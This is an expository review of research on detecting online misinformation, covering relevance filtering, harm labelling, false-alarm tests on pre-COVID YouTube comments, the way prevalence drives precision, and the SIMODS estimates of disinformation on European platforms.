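Filtering for relevance first reduces the amount of fact-checking, because irrelevant texts such as recipes don't need to be checked. But any relevant falsehood the filter removes can't be recovered later. If a filter keeps 90% of relevant falsehoods and a detector then finds 80% of those, the combined recall is 72%.

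Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and colleagues (2020) trained separate models for relevance and misinformation. Their dataset, *Mega-COV*, contains about 1.5 billion tweets from a million users, and most of it is not about COVID-19. To train the relevance model, they used about 2.3 million tweets with COVID-19 hashtags as relevant examples and a similar number of tweets from 2019 as irrelevant ones. They deleted the hashtags so the model could not rely on them. The model classified 98% of held-out tweets correctly. On two other datasets that are supposed to be entirely about COVID-19, it recognised 76% of tweets as relevant in CoAID and 89% in ReCOVery.

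Abdul-Mageed and colleagues ran two models on 30 million English posts from 2020: a misinformation model trained on CoAID and ReCOVery, and a model that classified posts by their relevance to COVID-19. The misinformation model labeled 2.3% of original tweets fake, but the relevance model classed 92% of original tweets as unrelated to COVID-19. The 2.3% is not a rate of COVID-19 misinformation, because the flagged tweets could be about any topic.

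Using the two models together worked better. Two annotators read 150 random posts that one model had classified as relevant and the other as fake, and agreed that all were about COVID-19. Without outside sources, they judged 39% of the posts fake and 3% true, and could not tell for 57%. This supports the relevance model, at least for posts of this kind, but the precision of the misinformation model remains largely unknown.

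The relevance model also seems to have misjudged retweets badly. It classed 99.84% of them as being about COVID-19, against 8% of original tweets. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues conclude that people were retweeting almost nothing else, but the model seems more likely to have learned to recognise something about the format of retweets.

### Separate questions about harm and public interest

A false post about vaccines may not deserve attention, for instance because it is trivial or an obvious joke. Alam and colleagues split the decision into seven questions, which they developed with journalists, fact-checkers and a health ministry. Annotators answered questions 2 to 5 only if they had answered yes to question 1.

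| Question | Yes | Agreement (English) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim? | 64% | 0.75 |
| 2. Does it appear to contain false information? | 13% | 0.67 |
| 3. Will the claim affect or interest the general public? | 94% | 0.64 |
| 4. Does it appear harmful to society, people, companies or products? | 18% | 0.66 |
| 5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | 29% | 0.70 |
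| 6. Is the tweet harmful to society, and why? | 13% | 0.40 |
| 7. Should it get the attention of a government body? | 32% | 0.69 |

The percentages for questions 2 to 5 are shares of the tweets with a factual claim. Agreement is the average kappa between each annotator and the final label. The annotators helped decide that label, so the kappa values probably overstate how much they agreed with each other.

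The first question removes more than a third of the tweets before anyone has to judge whether they are true. The second asks only whether a claim seems credible, which Alam and colleagues say plainly is not fact-checking. The third hardly separates the tweets, because they had chosen the most liked and retweeted ones. Nearly all of these were of public interest, so a program that always answered yes would be right 94% of the time.

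Recording harm separately from truth matters because a tweet can be harmful without being false. Annotators rated 637 English tweets as harmful, but they thought only 184 contained false information and were unsure about 213. They therefore rated at least 240 tweets as harmful without thinking they were false. One tweet blamed Boris Johnson for closing Britain's bars and restaurants too late and said this was costing lives. The annotators decided it probably contained no false information but was "definitely harmful".

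That example also shows the danger of such a label. The definition of harm covers content that attacks a person, so it can include ordinary political criticism. A platform that removed everything labelled "harmful" would remove some of this criticism. Alam and colleagues warn that people could misuse the dataset to moderate posts unfairly.

Labelling each question separately can also help a model learn. When Alam and colleagues trained BERT on questions 2 to 5 together, its F1 rose from 62 to 77 on the need for fact-checking and from 56 to 68 on harm. It fell from 83 to 72 on public interest, perhaps because the answers to that question were so lopsided. F1 here is averaged across the possible answers, weighted by how common each one is.

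COVID-HeRA instead combines truth and harm in a single scale, classing each tweet as real news, a refutation of misinformation, or misinformation that is "highly severe", "possibly severe" or "other". Recommending chlorine dioxide as a cure is highly severe, and saying that vitamin C protects against the virus is possibly severe. "Other" covers misinformation that is unlikely to change anyone's health decisions, such as a rumour that Pope Francis had tested positive. The scale is convenient for a health agency, but it has no category for a tweet that is harmful but not false. *MASH* (2025), a dataset of posts about hurricanes, has separate labels for humanitarian content, bias and truth.

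### Testing detectors on comments from before the pandemic

A dataset about one subject usually has few off-topic items, so its own test set is a poor measure of how a detector will treat them. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh found a way to check this without labeling comments by hand. Comments posted before COVID-19 appeared cannot be misinformation about the disease, so a detector is wrong whenever it flags one as COVID-19 misinformation.

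The researchers started with 33.3 million comments posted on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News between January 2014 and November 2020. They took 12 December 2019 as the start of the outbreak, following the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's timeline, and randomly sampled a million comments from each side of that date. A good detector should flag almost none of the comments from before the outbreak.

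The right rate for the newer comments is about 1.7%, based on the hand-checked sample of 5,000 described earlier. Two annotators checked that sample against sources such as the World Health Organization, Reuters and PolitiFact. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, and they set aside 13 comments they could not judge.

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh trained a BERT model on each of four COVID-19 datasets. A fifth model, trained on the tweets of Alam and colleagues, failed to learn, possibly because only 61 of the 1,102 tweets they used were misinformation. These are the results for the other four, in percent:

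| Trained on | F1 for misinformation, own test set | Older comments flagged | Newer comments flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infodemic (tweets) | 78.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MisCov19 (tweets) | 69.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Rumor (news and tweets) | 89.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 |
| CoAID (news) | 91.2 | 62.2 | 60.5 |

The CoAID model had the best score on its own test set but was by far the worst on the old comments. It flagged about 622,000 of the million as COVID-19 misinformation, although all of them were written before the disease existed. About three quarters of the CoAID items in this experiment were misinformation, and most were short texts from news media, so the model had seen very little that resembled an ordinary YouTube comment.

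The last two columns are almost the same for every model, so the pandemic barely changed how much the detectors flagged. This suggests that they were mostly reacting to something else. Even the Infodemic model has this problem. It flagged 2.0% of the newer comments, close to the true rate of 1.7%, but it also flagged 1.7% of comments from before the outbreak, when it should have flagged none. If it made mistakes at the same rate after the outbreak, only about one in six of the newer comments it flagged was misinformation. That estimate is rough, because the rates varied by about 1.5 points between training runs.

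Yoo and KhudaBukhsh suggest two reasons for the false alarms. A model may treat a single word as a sign of misinformation. If "hoax" appears only in the misinformation examples in its training data, it will probably flag "this impeachment is a hoax". Or a comment may be so unlike the training data that the model has no good basis for classifying it but must still give an answer.

A model trained on all five datasets together had the same problem. Four of the five newer comments that it most confidently classified as COVID-19 misinformation were not about COVID-19. One of them accused Joe Biden and Barack Obama of directly funding missiles fired at American troops. A fact-checker might well object to that claim, so the model may have been wrong only about its topic.

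However, the test measures only false alarms on off-topic content. The old comments contain no accurate statements about COVID-19, so they cannot show whether a detector mistakes such statements for false ones. A program that flagged every mention of the virus would pass, and so would one that never flagged anything. A researcher still needs labelled items to measure everything else.

### Adding old comments to the training data

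Yoo and KhudaBukhsh then used the old comments to improve the detector. Starting with the model trained on all five datasets, they repeated these steps:

1. Run the model on the million older comments.
2. Take the 500 that it most confidently calls COVID-19 misinformation.
3. Add them to the training data as examples of content that is not misinformation.
4. Retrain the model, and stop when its F1 on the validation data falls.

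This is a version of active learning, in which a program chooses the items that would be most useful to label. A person normally labels them, but here the labels came from the dates. The first round cut the share of older comments flagged from 14.3% to 1.7%, and the second cut it to 0.2%. A third round lowered the validation score, so the researchers stopped at 1,000 added comments.

They also tried several alternatives:

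| Added to the training data | Older comments flagged | Newer comments flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 most confident mistakes, in two rounds | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 most confident mistakes, all at once | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 random older comments | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 random newer comments | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 newer comments with the model's own labels | 20.8% | 19.7% |

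Random comments account for about three quarters of the improvement, so a large part of the problem was that the model had seen too little ordinary content. Choosing the mistakes instead of random comments still reduces false alarms on a million older comments from 37,000 to about 2,000. Letting the model label new examples itself made things worse, presumably because it learned from its own errors.

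Yoo and KhudaBukhsh took the 1,000 added comments from the same million they used to measure false alarms. This overlap cannot explain the result, because roughly 141,000 false alarms disappeared. The false alarm rate also fell for the newer comments, none of which they added in this procedure.

A detector can also reduce false alarms by missing more misinformation. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh report only averages across both classes for their combined test set, which has 558 items of misinformation and 5,634 others. Figures calculated from those averages suggest that recall for misinformation stayed at about 70% while precision rose from about 35% to about 75%. On this test set, then, the detector seems to have raised fewer false alarms without missing much more misinformation. The test set includes the hand-checked YouTube sample, but the averages do not show how many of that sample's 83 false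 comments the detector caught.

The method depends on a clear starting date, and even COVID-19 is an imperfect case because conspiracy theories about vaccines and bioweapons are older than the pandemic. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh read 200 of the 1,000 added comments and found two with misinformation about other diseases, including one that described flu shots as Bill Gates's tool for controlling the population. Similar claims count as misinformation in the COVID-19 datasets, so adding the older ones as negatives might teach a model to tell diseases apart or might just confuse it.

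Many subjects have no starting date. The health ministry could not use this method for vaccine misinformation in general, which is as old as vaccines. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh raise the same problem for racism and antisemitism. They suggest taking negatives from a strictly moderated community, where such posts should be rare. Another option is to treat random current posts as negatives and accept a few wrong labels. Their test with newer comments simulates this. At a rate of 1.7%, about 17 of the 1,000 would have been mislabeled misinformation, and the model still improved a lot.

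### Off-topic posts among the "real news"

Old comments make good negatives for the question "is this COVID-19 misinformation?" because the correct answer is no. The same kind of post can introduce errors into a dataset whose labels are supposed to mean true and false. COVID-HeRA seems to have this problem. Its tweets come from CoAID, and Dharawat and colleagues had people re-examine only the 3,305 that CoAID classed as misinformation. The other 57,981 kept their "real news" label.

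Asher, Bohlman and Kleyensteuber (2023), in *Not cool, calm or collected*, trained a detector on 6,355 of these tweets. When they examined its errors, they found many "real news" tweets that had nothing to do with COVID-19, including one from an apartment company offering "easy decor tips" for spring. They argue that such tweets may have taught the model to recognise real news by irrelevant features. A model that learned to label any tweet that doesn't mention the virus as real news would also label a false football rumour as real.

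This is plausible, but they did not count the off-topic tweets, or test it by removing them and retraining. Their model did label too many tweets as real news. Its precision and recall imply that it gave that label to about 81% of the test tweets, when the true share was 48%. But real news made up 70% of the training tweets, which could explain much of the excess by itself.

The Mega-COV results may be further evidence that CoAID contains off-topic tweets. The relevance model rejected 24% of CoAID's tweets, and Abdul-Mageed and colleagues counted all of these as errors because CoAID was supposed to be entirely about COVID-19. If CoAID contains many tweets about home decor, some of those rejections were correct. Topic labels would have shown which ones. They would also have let researchers keep the decor tweet as a negative example when building a detector for COVID-19 misinformation, or leave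 it out when training a model to judge truth.

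## How class proportions change a detector's measured performance

Misinformation made up 37% of the five COVID-19 datasets that Yoo and KhudaBukhsh combined, but only 1.7% of the YouTube comments they checked. This difference would lower a detector's precision even if the detector judged the comments as well as the test items, because ordinary comments are so much more common on YouTube that they would cause many more false alarms for each piece of misinformation found.

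### Calculating precision from prevalence

Precision depends on recall, r, the false positive rate, f, and prevalence, p, which is the share of posts that are false. Out of all posts, the detector therefore flags a share pr correctly and a share (1 − p)f by mistake, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that a detector has r = 0.93 and f = 0.07. If 47.7% of posts are false, as in a nearly balanced benchmark, its precision is 0.477 × 0.93 / (0.477 × 0.93 + 0.523 × 0.07) ≈ 0.92. Here is what it would do with 10,000 posts at that prevalence, at the 1.7% found on YouTube, and at 0.15%:

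| Prevalence | False posts | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 47.7% | 4,770 | 4,436 | 366 | 92% |
| 1.7% | 170 | 158 | 688 | 19% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 14 | 699 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Between the last two rows, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the posts are ordinary in both, but there are far fewer false posts to find. At 0.15%, a moderator would have to read about 51 flagged posts for each false one. Counts like these help in planning how many moderators to hire. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), where prevalence is about 0.1%, measures investigators' workload in alerts per 10,000 transactions.

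The formula is a textbook result, but people can rarely check it on real data because they seldom know which detections are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case in finance where the wrong detections could be identified. The detector treated sudden price jumps in S&P 500 futures as signs of an economic announcement, and official calendars showed which announcements were real. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, every candidate was real and precision was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, only 10.5% were real and precision fell to 18.3%.

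The formula gave 17.7%, using the recall measured on those business days and a false positive rate of about 36% worked out from the detector's rule. Someone who averaged the two earlier results would have expected 95.5%. Nobody could have noticed the high false positive rate on the Federal Reserve's days, because there was nothing to flag wrongly. A test set with few ordinary items also makes a high false positive rate hard to notice.

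### Measures that move with prevalence

Take the detector with several thresholds described earlier, set to its middling one. If its error rates stay the same at every threshold, its scores change with prevalence like this:

| Measure | 47.7% false | 10% false | 1.7% false | 0.15% false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
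| ROC-AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.878 | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Recall depends only on the false posts, and the false positive rate depends only on the other posts, so adding more ordinary posts of the same kind changes neither, apart from chance variation. ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and 1 minus the false positive rate) depend only on these two rates, so they stay stable too. For this reason, *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, reports balanced accuracy alongside precision and F1.

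Ordinary accuracy rises in the table while precision collapses, because accuracy depends increasingly on how the detector treats ordinary posts. But the detector with r = 0.93 and f = 0.07 judges 93% of both classes correctly, so its accuracy is 93% at any prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists accuracy among the measures that stay the same in its example because the detector there is also equally accurate on both classes.

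F1 falls because precision falls. Macro-F1 is higher because it averages in the score of 0.97 for ordinary posts. The detector has a macro-F1 of 0.51 even though 98% of its flags are wrong.

Prevalence can even change which detector looks better. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) uses a hypothetical detector with r = 0.60 and f = 0.001. At 47.7% prevalence, its F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the detector with r = 0.93 and f = 0.07. At 1.7%, its F1 is 0.72 and the other detector's is 0.31. Someone who chose between them using a balanced benchmark would pick the wrong one for YouTube. The paper shows that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, can reverse a ranking in the same way. It suggests plotting scores against prevalence instead of giving a single number.

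Average precision changes with class proportions, although Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, calls it immune to them. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the prevalence of fake items, so a score of 0.50 is no better than chance on a balanced test set but very good when only 1.7% of items are fake. Some of the drop that Verma reports when the fake share falls from 46% to 12% may therefore come from the proportions alone. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating F1 and average precision at one reference prevalence, which makes scores from different datasets easier to compare.

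### Why a high ROC-AUC can hide an unusable detector

Half of the posts a detector flags will be false if its false positive rate is f = pr / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence of false posts and r is recall. With a recall of 0.93, f is 1.6% when prevalence is 1.7%, and 0.14% when prevalence is 0.15%. ROC-AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 0.14% make up only about one seven-hundredth of the range. A detector could catch almost nothing at those rates and still have a ROC-AUC close to 1.

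Low false positive rates are possible on some tasks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a rate of 0.82% for a spam filter. Combined with a recall of 0.93, that would give a precision of 66% at 1.7% prevalence, but only 15% at 0.15% prevalence.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a method for finding factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, where 4.8% of comments contained one. Among the 5% of comments that the method ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection. Asking GPT-5.5 for an overall judgement of each comment gave a similar ROC-AUC, but the comments it rated most suspicious were little more likely to contain errors than comments picked at random, so it would have been little help to someone with time to check only a few.

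*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a similar example from detecting AI-generated images. A combination of detectors had a ROC-AUC of about 0.998 in cross-validation on familiar kinds of images. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be 0.13, compared with 0.57 for a single detector with a much lower false positive rate.

Average precision is not always the better choice, though. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the choice should depend on how people will use the detector, and that rarity alone is not enough reason to prefer average precision. Suppose a detector ranks an ordinary post just above a false one. Swapping the two improves ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it improves average precision more near the top. Average precision therefore suits moderators who read only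 the highest-ranked posts, but it is less suitable for a health ministry if missing a dangerous rumour is much worse than reading a few extra posts.

McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by average precision can favour groups in which positives are more common. In their tests on data about people, the results were mixed where groups had similar rates of positives, and the effect was clearer where the rates differed more. For misinformation, the groups could be topics or languages, and a detector might improve on a topic where falsehoods are common while getting worse on one where they are rare. Neither summary number replaces precision and recall at the threshold moderators will use, calculated for the prevalence they expect.

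### Different proportions for training and testing

None of this means that training data should be 1.7% false. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, separates what a classifier learns about a post from what it learns about the proportions:

log odds that a post is false = evidence from the post + log odds of a false post in the training data

The last term is the same for every post, so in the ideal case, changing the training proportions shifts every score by the same amount. This changes the best threshold but not the ranking of the posts.

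When only 17 posts in every 1,000 are false, a detector trained on a limited sample has few false posts to learn from. It could also reach 98.3% accuracy by never flagging anything. Balancing the training data helps with both problems, but Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* that duplicating rare items can make a model fit those items too closely, and that discarding common items can lose useful information. Discarding seems especially unwise for misinformation, since Yoo and KhudaBukhsh greatly reduced false alarms by adding ordinary comments. It is probably better to collect more false posts, or give errors on them more weight in training, than to delete ordinary ones.

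A balanced test set is fine for measuring recall and the false positive rate. It misleads when researchers present its precision, F1 or average precision as the performance a user should expect.

### Correcting predicted probabilities

A detector trained on balanced data will also give probabilities that are far too high where falsehoods are rare. If a is the share of false posts in the training data, b is the share where the detector will run, and q is the probability it gives a post, then

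corrected probability = q(b/a) / [q(b/a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

Take a post that a detector trained on balanced data rates 90% likely to be false. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the corrected probability is

0.9 × 0.034 / (0.9 × 0.034 + 0.1 × 1.966) ≈ 0.13

The post is probably fine. The original probability would have to be 98.3% for the corrected one to reach 50%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this correction from Bayes' theorem. The correction assumes that the proportions of false and ordinary posts have changed, but not what the posts in each class are like. It also needs reliable probabilities from the detector and an estimate of the new prevalence of false posts. It doesn't change how the detector ranks posts, so it can't make the detector better at telling false posts from ordinary ones.

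### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Researchers can correct a balanced test set in much the same way, by giving its ordinary items more weight until the class proportions match those in real use. This gives the same precision as putting the measured r and f into the formula. Saito and Rehmsmeier say that test data should ideally have the same proportions as the population, but Brabec and colleagues argue against deleting items to match them. A test set of 1,000 posts with a prevalence of 1.7% has only 17 false posts, so a single miss lowers recall by about six percentage points.

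Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring recall and the false positive rate as precisely as possible, then calculating precision from them. They prove that the error in precision, at any prevalence, is no larger than the greater of the relative errors in those two rates. The false positive rate is usually harder to estimate. If it is 0.14%, a researcher needs about 18,000 ordinary posts to see 25 false alarms, and the standard error is still about 20% of the estimate.

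Adding more health news articles to a dataset, or reweighting the ones it has, doesn't show how a detector handles the jokes and arguments about football that people also post on a platform. If the detector treats those posts differently from health news, the false positive rate measured on the dataset is wrong for the platform, and so is any precision calculated from it.

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's results show how large this error can be. Their F1 scores for the two classes, together with the size of each dataset, are enough to work out roughly how often each model wrongly flagged ordinary items in its own test set:

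| Trained on | False positive rate, own test set | Comments from before COVID-19 flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoAID | 3% | 62.2% |
| MisCov19 | 5% | 7.6% |
| Infodemic | 14% | 1.7% |
| Rumor | 28% | 18.3% |

The calculation assumes that each test set has the same proportions as its full dataset. It also corrects an apparent error in Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's table, which lists 1,723 CoAID items as misinformation and 590 as ordinary. Their totals add up only if the two numbers are swapped, which makes misinformation about a quarter of CoAID rather than three quarters.

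Reweighting the CoAID model's test set to 1.7% misinformation would predict a precision of about 35%. But the model flagged 60.5% of the newer comments, so its precision there could not have been above 3% even if it had caught every false one. Reweighting can also predict too many false alarms. The Infodemic model raised far fewer on the old comments than on its own test set. Reweighting could not have revealed either result, because the test sets did not contain the necessary information.

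### A trial on 1.3 million websites

*Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) tested a detector on both a balanced dataset and live data. The detector used each site's registration and hosting details instead of its text, with the aim of catching disinformation sites early, possibly before they published anything. For instance, cheap consumer registrars were more common among disinformation sites than among real news sites. The training data contained 551 disinformation sites, 553 news sites and 555 other sites. On this dataset, the detector's precision-recall AUC for disinformation was 0.93 and its ROC-AUC was 0.95.

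They then ran it for five days on 1,326,151 websites found through new registrations, security certificates, Twitter and Reddit. They checked by hand a sample of 100 sites from Twitter that the detector had classed as disinformation. Five were disinformation, a precision of 0.05. With so small a sample, the true precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Hounsel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the drop:

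- Disinformation sites are very rare among all websites, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if the detector works well.
- The training data was getting old, and current sites may have different registration and hosting habits.
- Only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, while all the news sites were, so the detector may have learned to recognise defunct websites.

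Rarity alone could explain the whole drop. If the detector had kept a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a prevalence of 0.3% would lower its precision to 0.05. But the other two explanations fit that precision equally well, and correcting the proportions would not fix either problem.

Hounsel and colleagues still thought a detector with this precision could plausibly be deployed if people checked its results. They could discard false alarms quickly, and they found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. Their view is reasonable if each check takes a minute or two and nothing happens to a site until someone has looked at it. It also depends on the number of flags, since flagging just 1% of the sites in the trial would give people about 2,650 to check each day.

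If sites were blocked automatically, about 95 of every 100 blocked would be blocked wrongly. Even warning labels could do damage. *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter* (2018) found in early user trials that a low false positive rate was essential, because major newspapers publish so much that wrongly flagging a small fraction of it erodes users' trust.

Hounsel and colleagues mention a similar system, by Chen and Freire, that also did much worse live than on historical data. Newer live trials with a published precision are hard to find. *FNDaaS* (2022) tested a detector on 100 websites that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had recently assessed. The detector flagged 19 as fake news. Of the 24 sites it classified as real with the most confidence, 22 were real. But somebody had already chosen to rate all 100 sites, so they probably included far more fake news than a random sample of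 the web would.

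## Measuring and sampling realistic proportions of disinformation

The precision formula needs a value for prevalence, and published estimates range from 0.15% to 25%. These estimates may be compatible, because researchers divide the false content they find by different totals. Some use all the time people spend on media, others all the comments in one place, and others only the views of posts about subjects such as politics and health. Anyone building a realistic dataset has to choose the total that matches what the detector will process.

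### The choice of denominator

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, measured how American adults spent their time with media from 2016 to 2018. They combined data from panels that the ratings companies Nielsen and Comscore use to track television, computers and phones. Fake news meant time on 98 websites, plus an estimate of the time people spent seeing those sites' headlines on social media and in search results. Adults spent an average of 460 minutes a day on media and 0.15% of that on fake news, or about 41 seconds. Those 41 seconds are a much larger share of some smaller totals:

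| Total | Minutes per day | Share that is fake news |
|---|---:|---:|
| All media | 460 | 0.15% |
| Online media | 227 | 0.3% |
| All news, including television | about 65 | 1% |
| Online news | about 10 | about 7% |

The shares of online media and online news are calculated from the minutes that Allen and colleagues report. For a service that scans the news articles people open online, 7% is a better guide than 0.15%, although it is a share of time, not of articles. All four figures have the weaknesses of publisher-level labels and leave out false claims in posts without links. They also predate most of TikTok's growth.

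Estimates can differ even when researchers count the same kind of content. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, studied 16,442 accounts belonging to registered voters. They counted a link as an exposure if an account the voter followed had posted it, whether or not the voter saw it. Fake news outlets accounted for 5.0% of all exposures to political links, but only 1.18% of the political links in the average voter's feed. The overall share is higher because it is dominated by a small group of very heavy users: 1% of the panel received 80% of the exposures to fake news. The average leaves out the most extreme accounts and weights the rest equally. A platform planning its moderators' workload needs a figure like the overall share, while the average is better for describing what a typical voter might have seen.

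Experts also disagree about whether samples should include content on unrelated subjects. The European Digital Media Observatory, which proposed ways to monitor the EU's code on disinformation, recommended measuring the share of disinformation in a random sample of content. A group of experts who commented on the proposal wanted disinformation compared with content on similar topics instead. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback followed the experts' advice in the Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically (SIMODS) project. It published the results for 17 March to 13 April 2025 in *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* and those for October 2025 in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*.

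These are the main estimates with their denominators:

| Source | Share | Denominator | What counts as false |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 0.15% | Time on all media | Time on 98 websites |
| Allen and colleagues | 1% | Time on news | Time on 98 websites |
| Grinberg and colleagues | 1.18% | Political links in the average voter's Twitter feed | Links to fake news outlets |
| Grinberg and colleagues | 5.0% | All exposures to political links in the panel | Links to fake news outlets |
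| Yoo and KhudaBukhsh | 1.7% | Random comments on four YouTube news channels | COVID-19 misinformation |
| Science Feedback, spring 2025 | 2.3% (LinkedIn) to 20.2% (TikTok) | Widely viewed posts on chosen topics | Misleading claims that may cause public harm |
| Science Feedback, October 2025 | 1.0% (LinkedIn) to 25.0% (TikTok) | Widely viewed posts on chosen topics | Misleading claims that may cause public harm |

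The definition of "false" also changes from row to row, so the table is not evidence that misinformation has become more common since 2016.

### How SIMODS measures prevalence

SIMODS collected the posts that Amarasinghe and colleagues analysed. The posts come from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They cover five subjects that attract both public interest and misinformation, including the war in Ukraine and national politics. The researchers asked every platform for a random sample of posts under the EU's Digital Services Act, but only LinkedIn supplied one, so they had to search the other five by keyword.

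Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords for each language. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky", and the other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". Each keyword had to return recent posts with more than 50,000 views or 1,000 interactions. The fact-checkers also dropped any ambiguous or misinformation keyword whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This selection helps find misinformation, but it probably also raises its share of the collection by an unknown amount. LinkedIn's random sample did not go through this selection, which may explain part of the gap between LinkedIn and the other platforms.

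The searches and the LinkedIn sample produced about 2.6 million posts in the first wave and 3.3 million in the second. The researchers used a language model to remove irrelevant posts from a subset, then drew 500 posts for each platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. This kind of sample estimates the share of views that go to false posts, rather than the share of posts that are false. If one false video has 910,000 views and nine accurate ones have 10,000 each, only 10% of the videos are false, but the false one has 91% of the views. Science Feedback argues that weighting by views also reduces the influence of each platform's search ranking, but it can't correct for posts that the search never returned.

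One fact-checker in each country then labelled every post, and a second independently labelled a random fifth of them. In October the two agreed on 85% of the posts that both had labelled. Many of their disagreements were about whether a post was credible or unverifiable, a category that consists mostly of opinion. Those disagreements have no effect on the result, because prevalence is

M / (M + C + U)

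where M is the number of posts labelled as misinformation, C the number labelled credible and U the number labelled unverifiable. A false claim counts towards M only if it may cause public harm.

The formula omits "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without necessarily saying anything false, and "abusive" posts, which contain material such as hate speech or spam. Adding both to the denominator would lower TikTok's October prevalence from 25% to about 19%. Science Feedback also reports a broader measure of problematic content that counts both categories alongside misinformation. TikTok's figure on that measure is 43%.

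### Results from the two waves

These are the two sets of prevalence estimates, with 95% confidence intervals that cover sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers:

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
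| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

Science Feedback treats the similarity between the waves as evidence that its method is sound. The similarity is good evidence that the method is repeatable, but a method with a constant bias would be repeatable too.

The increases on TikTok and YouTube are hard to interpret because the researchers changed how they collected videos. By October they had access to both platforms' research interfaces. Their TikTok collection grew from 15,270 videos averaging about 540,000 views to 106,722 videos averaging about 23,000. Misinformation may have become more common on TikTok, or the second collection may have reached a different kind of video.

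The platform averages also hide large differences between countries. In October, TikTok's prevalence was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain. The researchers took the same size sample from each country, so Slovakia counts for about as much as France in the average.

Health was the largest subject in both waves, with about 43% of the misinformation. In October, the war in Ukraine accounted for about 23%, national politics for 12%, migration for 7.7% and climate for 6.4%. The most common health narrative was that diet, natural remedies or folk remedies can treat major diseases. On Instagram, about 80% of the misinformation was about health. These are shares of all misinformation, so they don't show that health posts are more likely to be false than posts about migration. Health could rank first just because people watch a lot of health videos or because the keywords found more of them.

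In the second wave, fact-checkers also looked for AI-generated images and video in the misinformation posts. They found such visuals in 24% of these posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Misinformation made up 25% of the TikTok posts in the prevalence calculation, so misinformation with AI-generated visuals made up about 6% of them. The fact-checkers relied on what they could see and did not try to identify AI-written text, so the true share of AI-generated misinformation may be higher.

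Only 16.5% of these AI-generated posts had a visible label saying so. Science Feedback reports 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and describes each figure as the proportion of that platform's posts with a label. That description must be wrong, because the overall rate can't be 16.5% if no platform's rate exceeds 14%. The three figures add up to 16.7%, so they are probably shares of all the AI-generated misinformation on the six platforms. If so, the labelling rate on TikTok was higher than 14%.

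### How uncertain the estimates are

The intervals above do not include the uncertainty from the choice of keywords. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who worked with Science Feedback on SIMODS, reanalysed the first wave to find out how much that choice affects the estimates.

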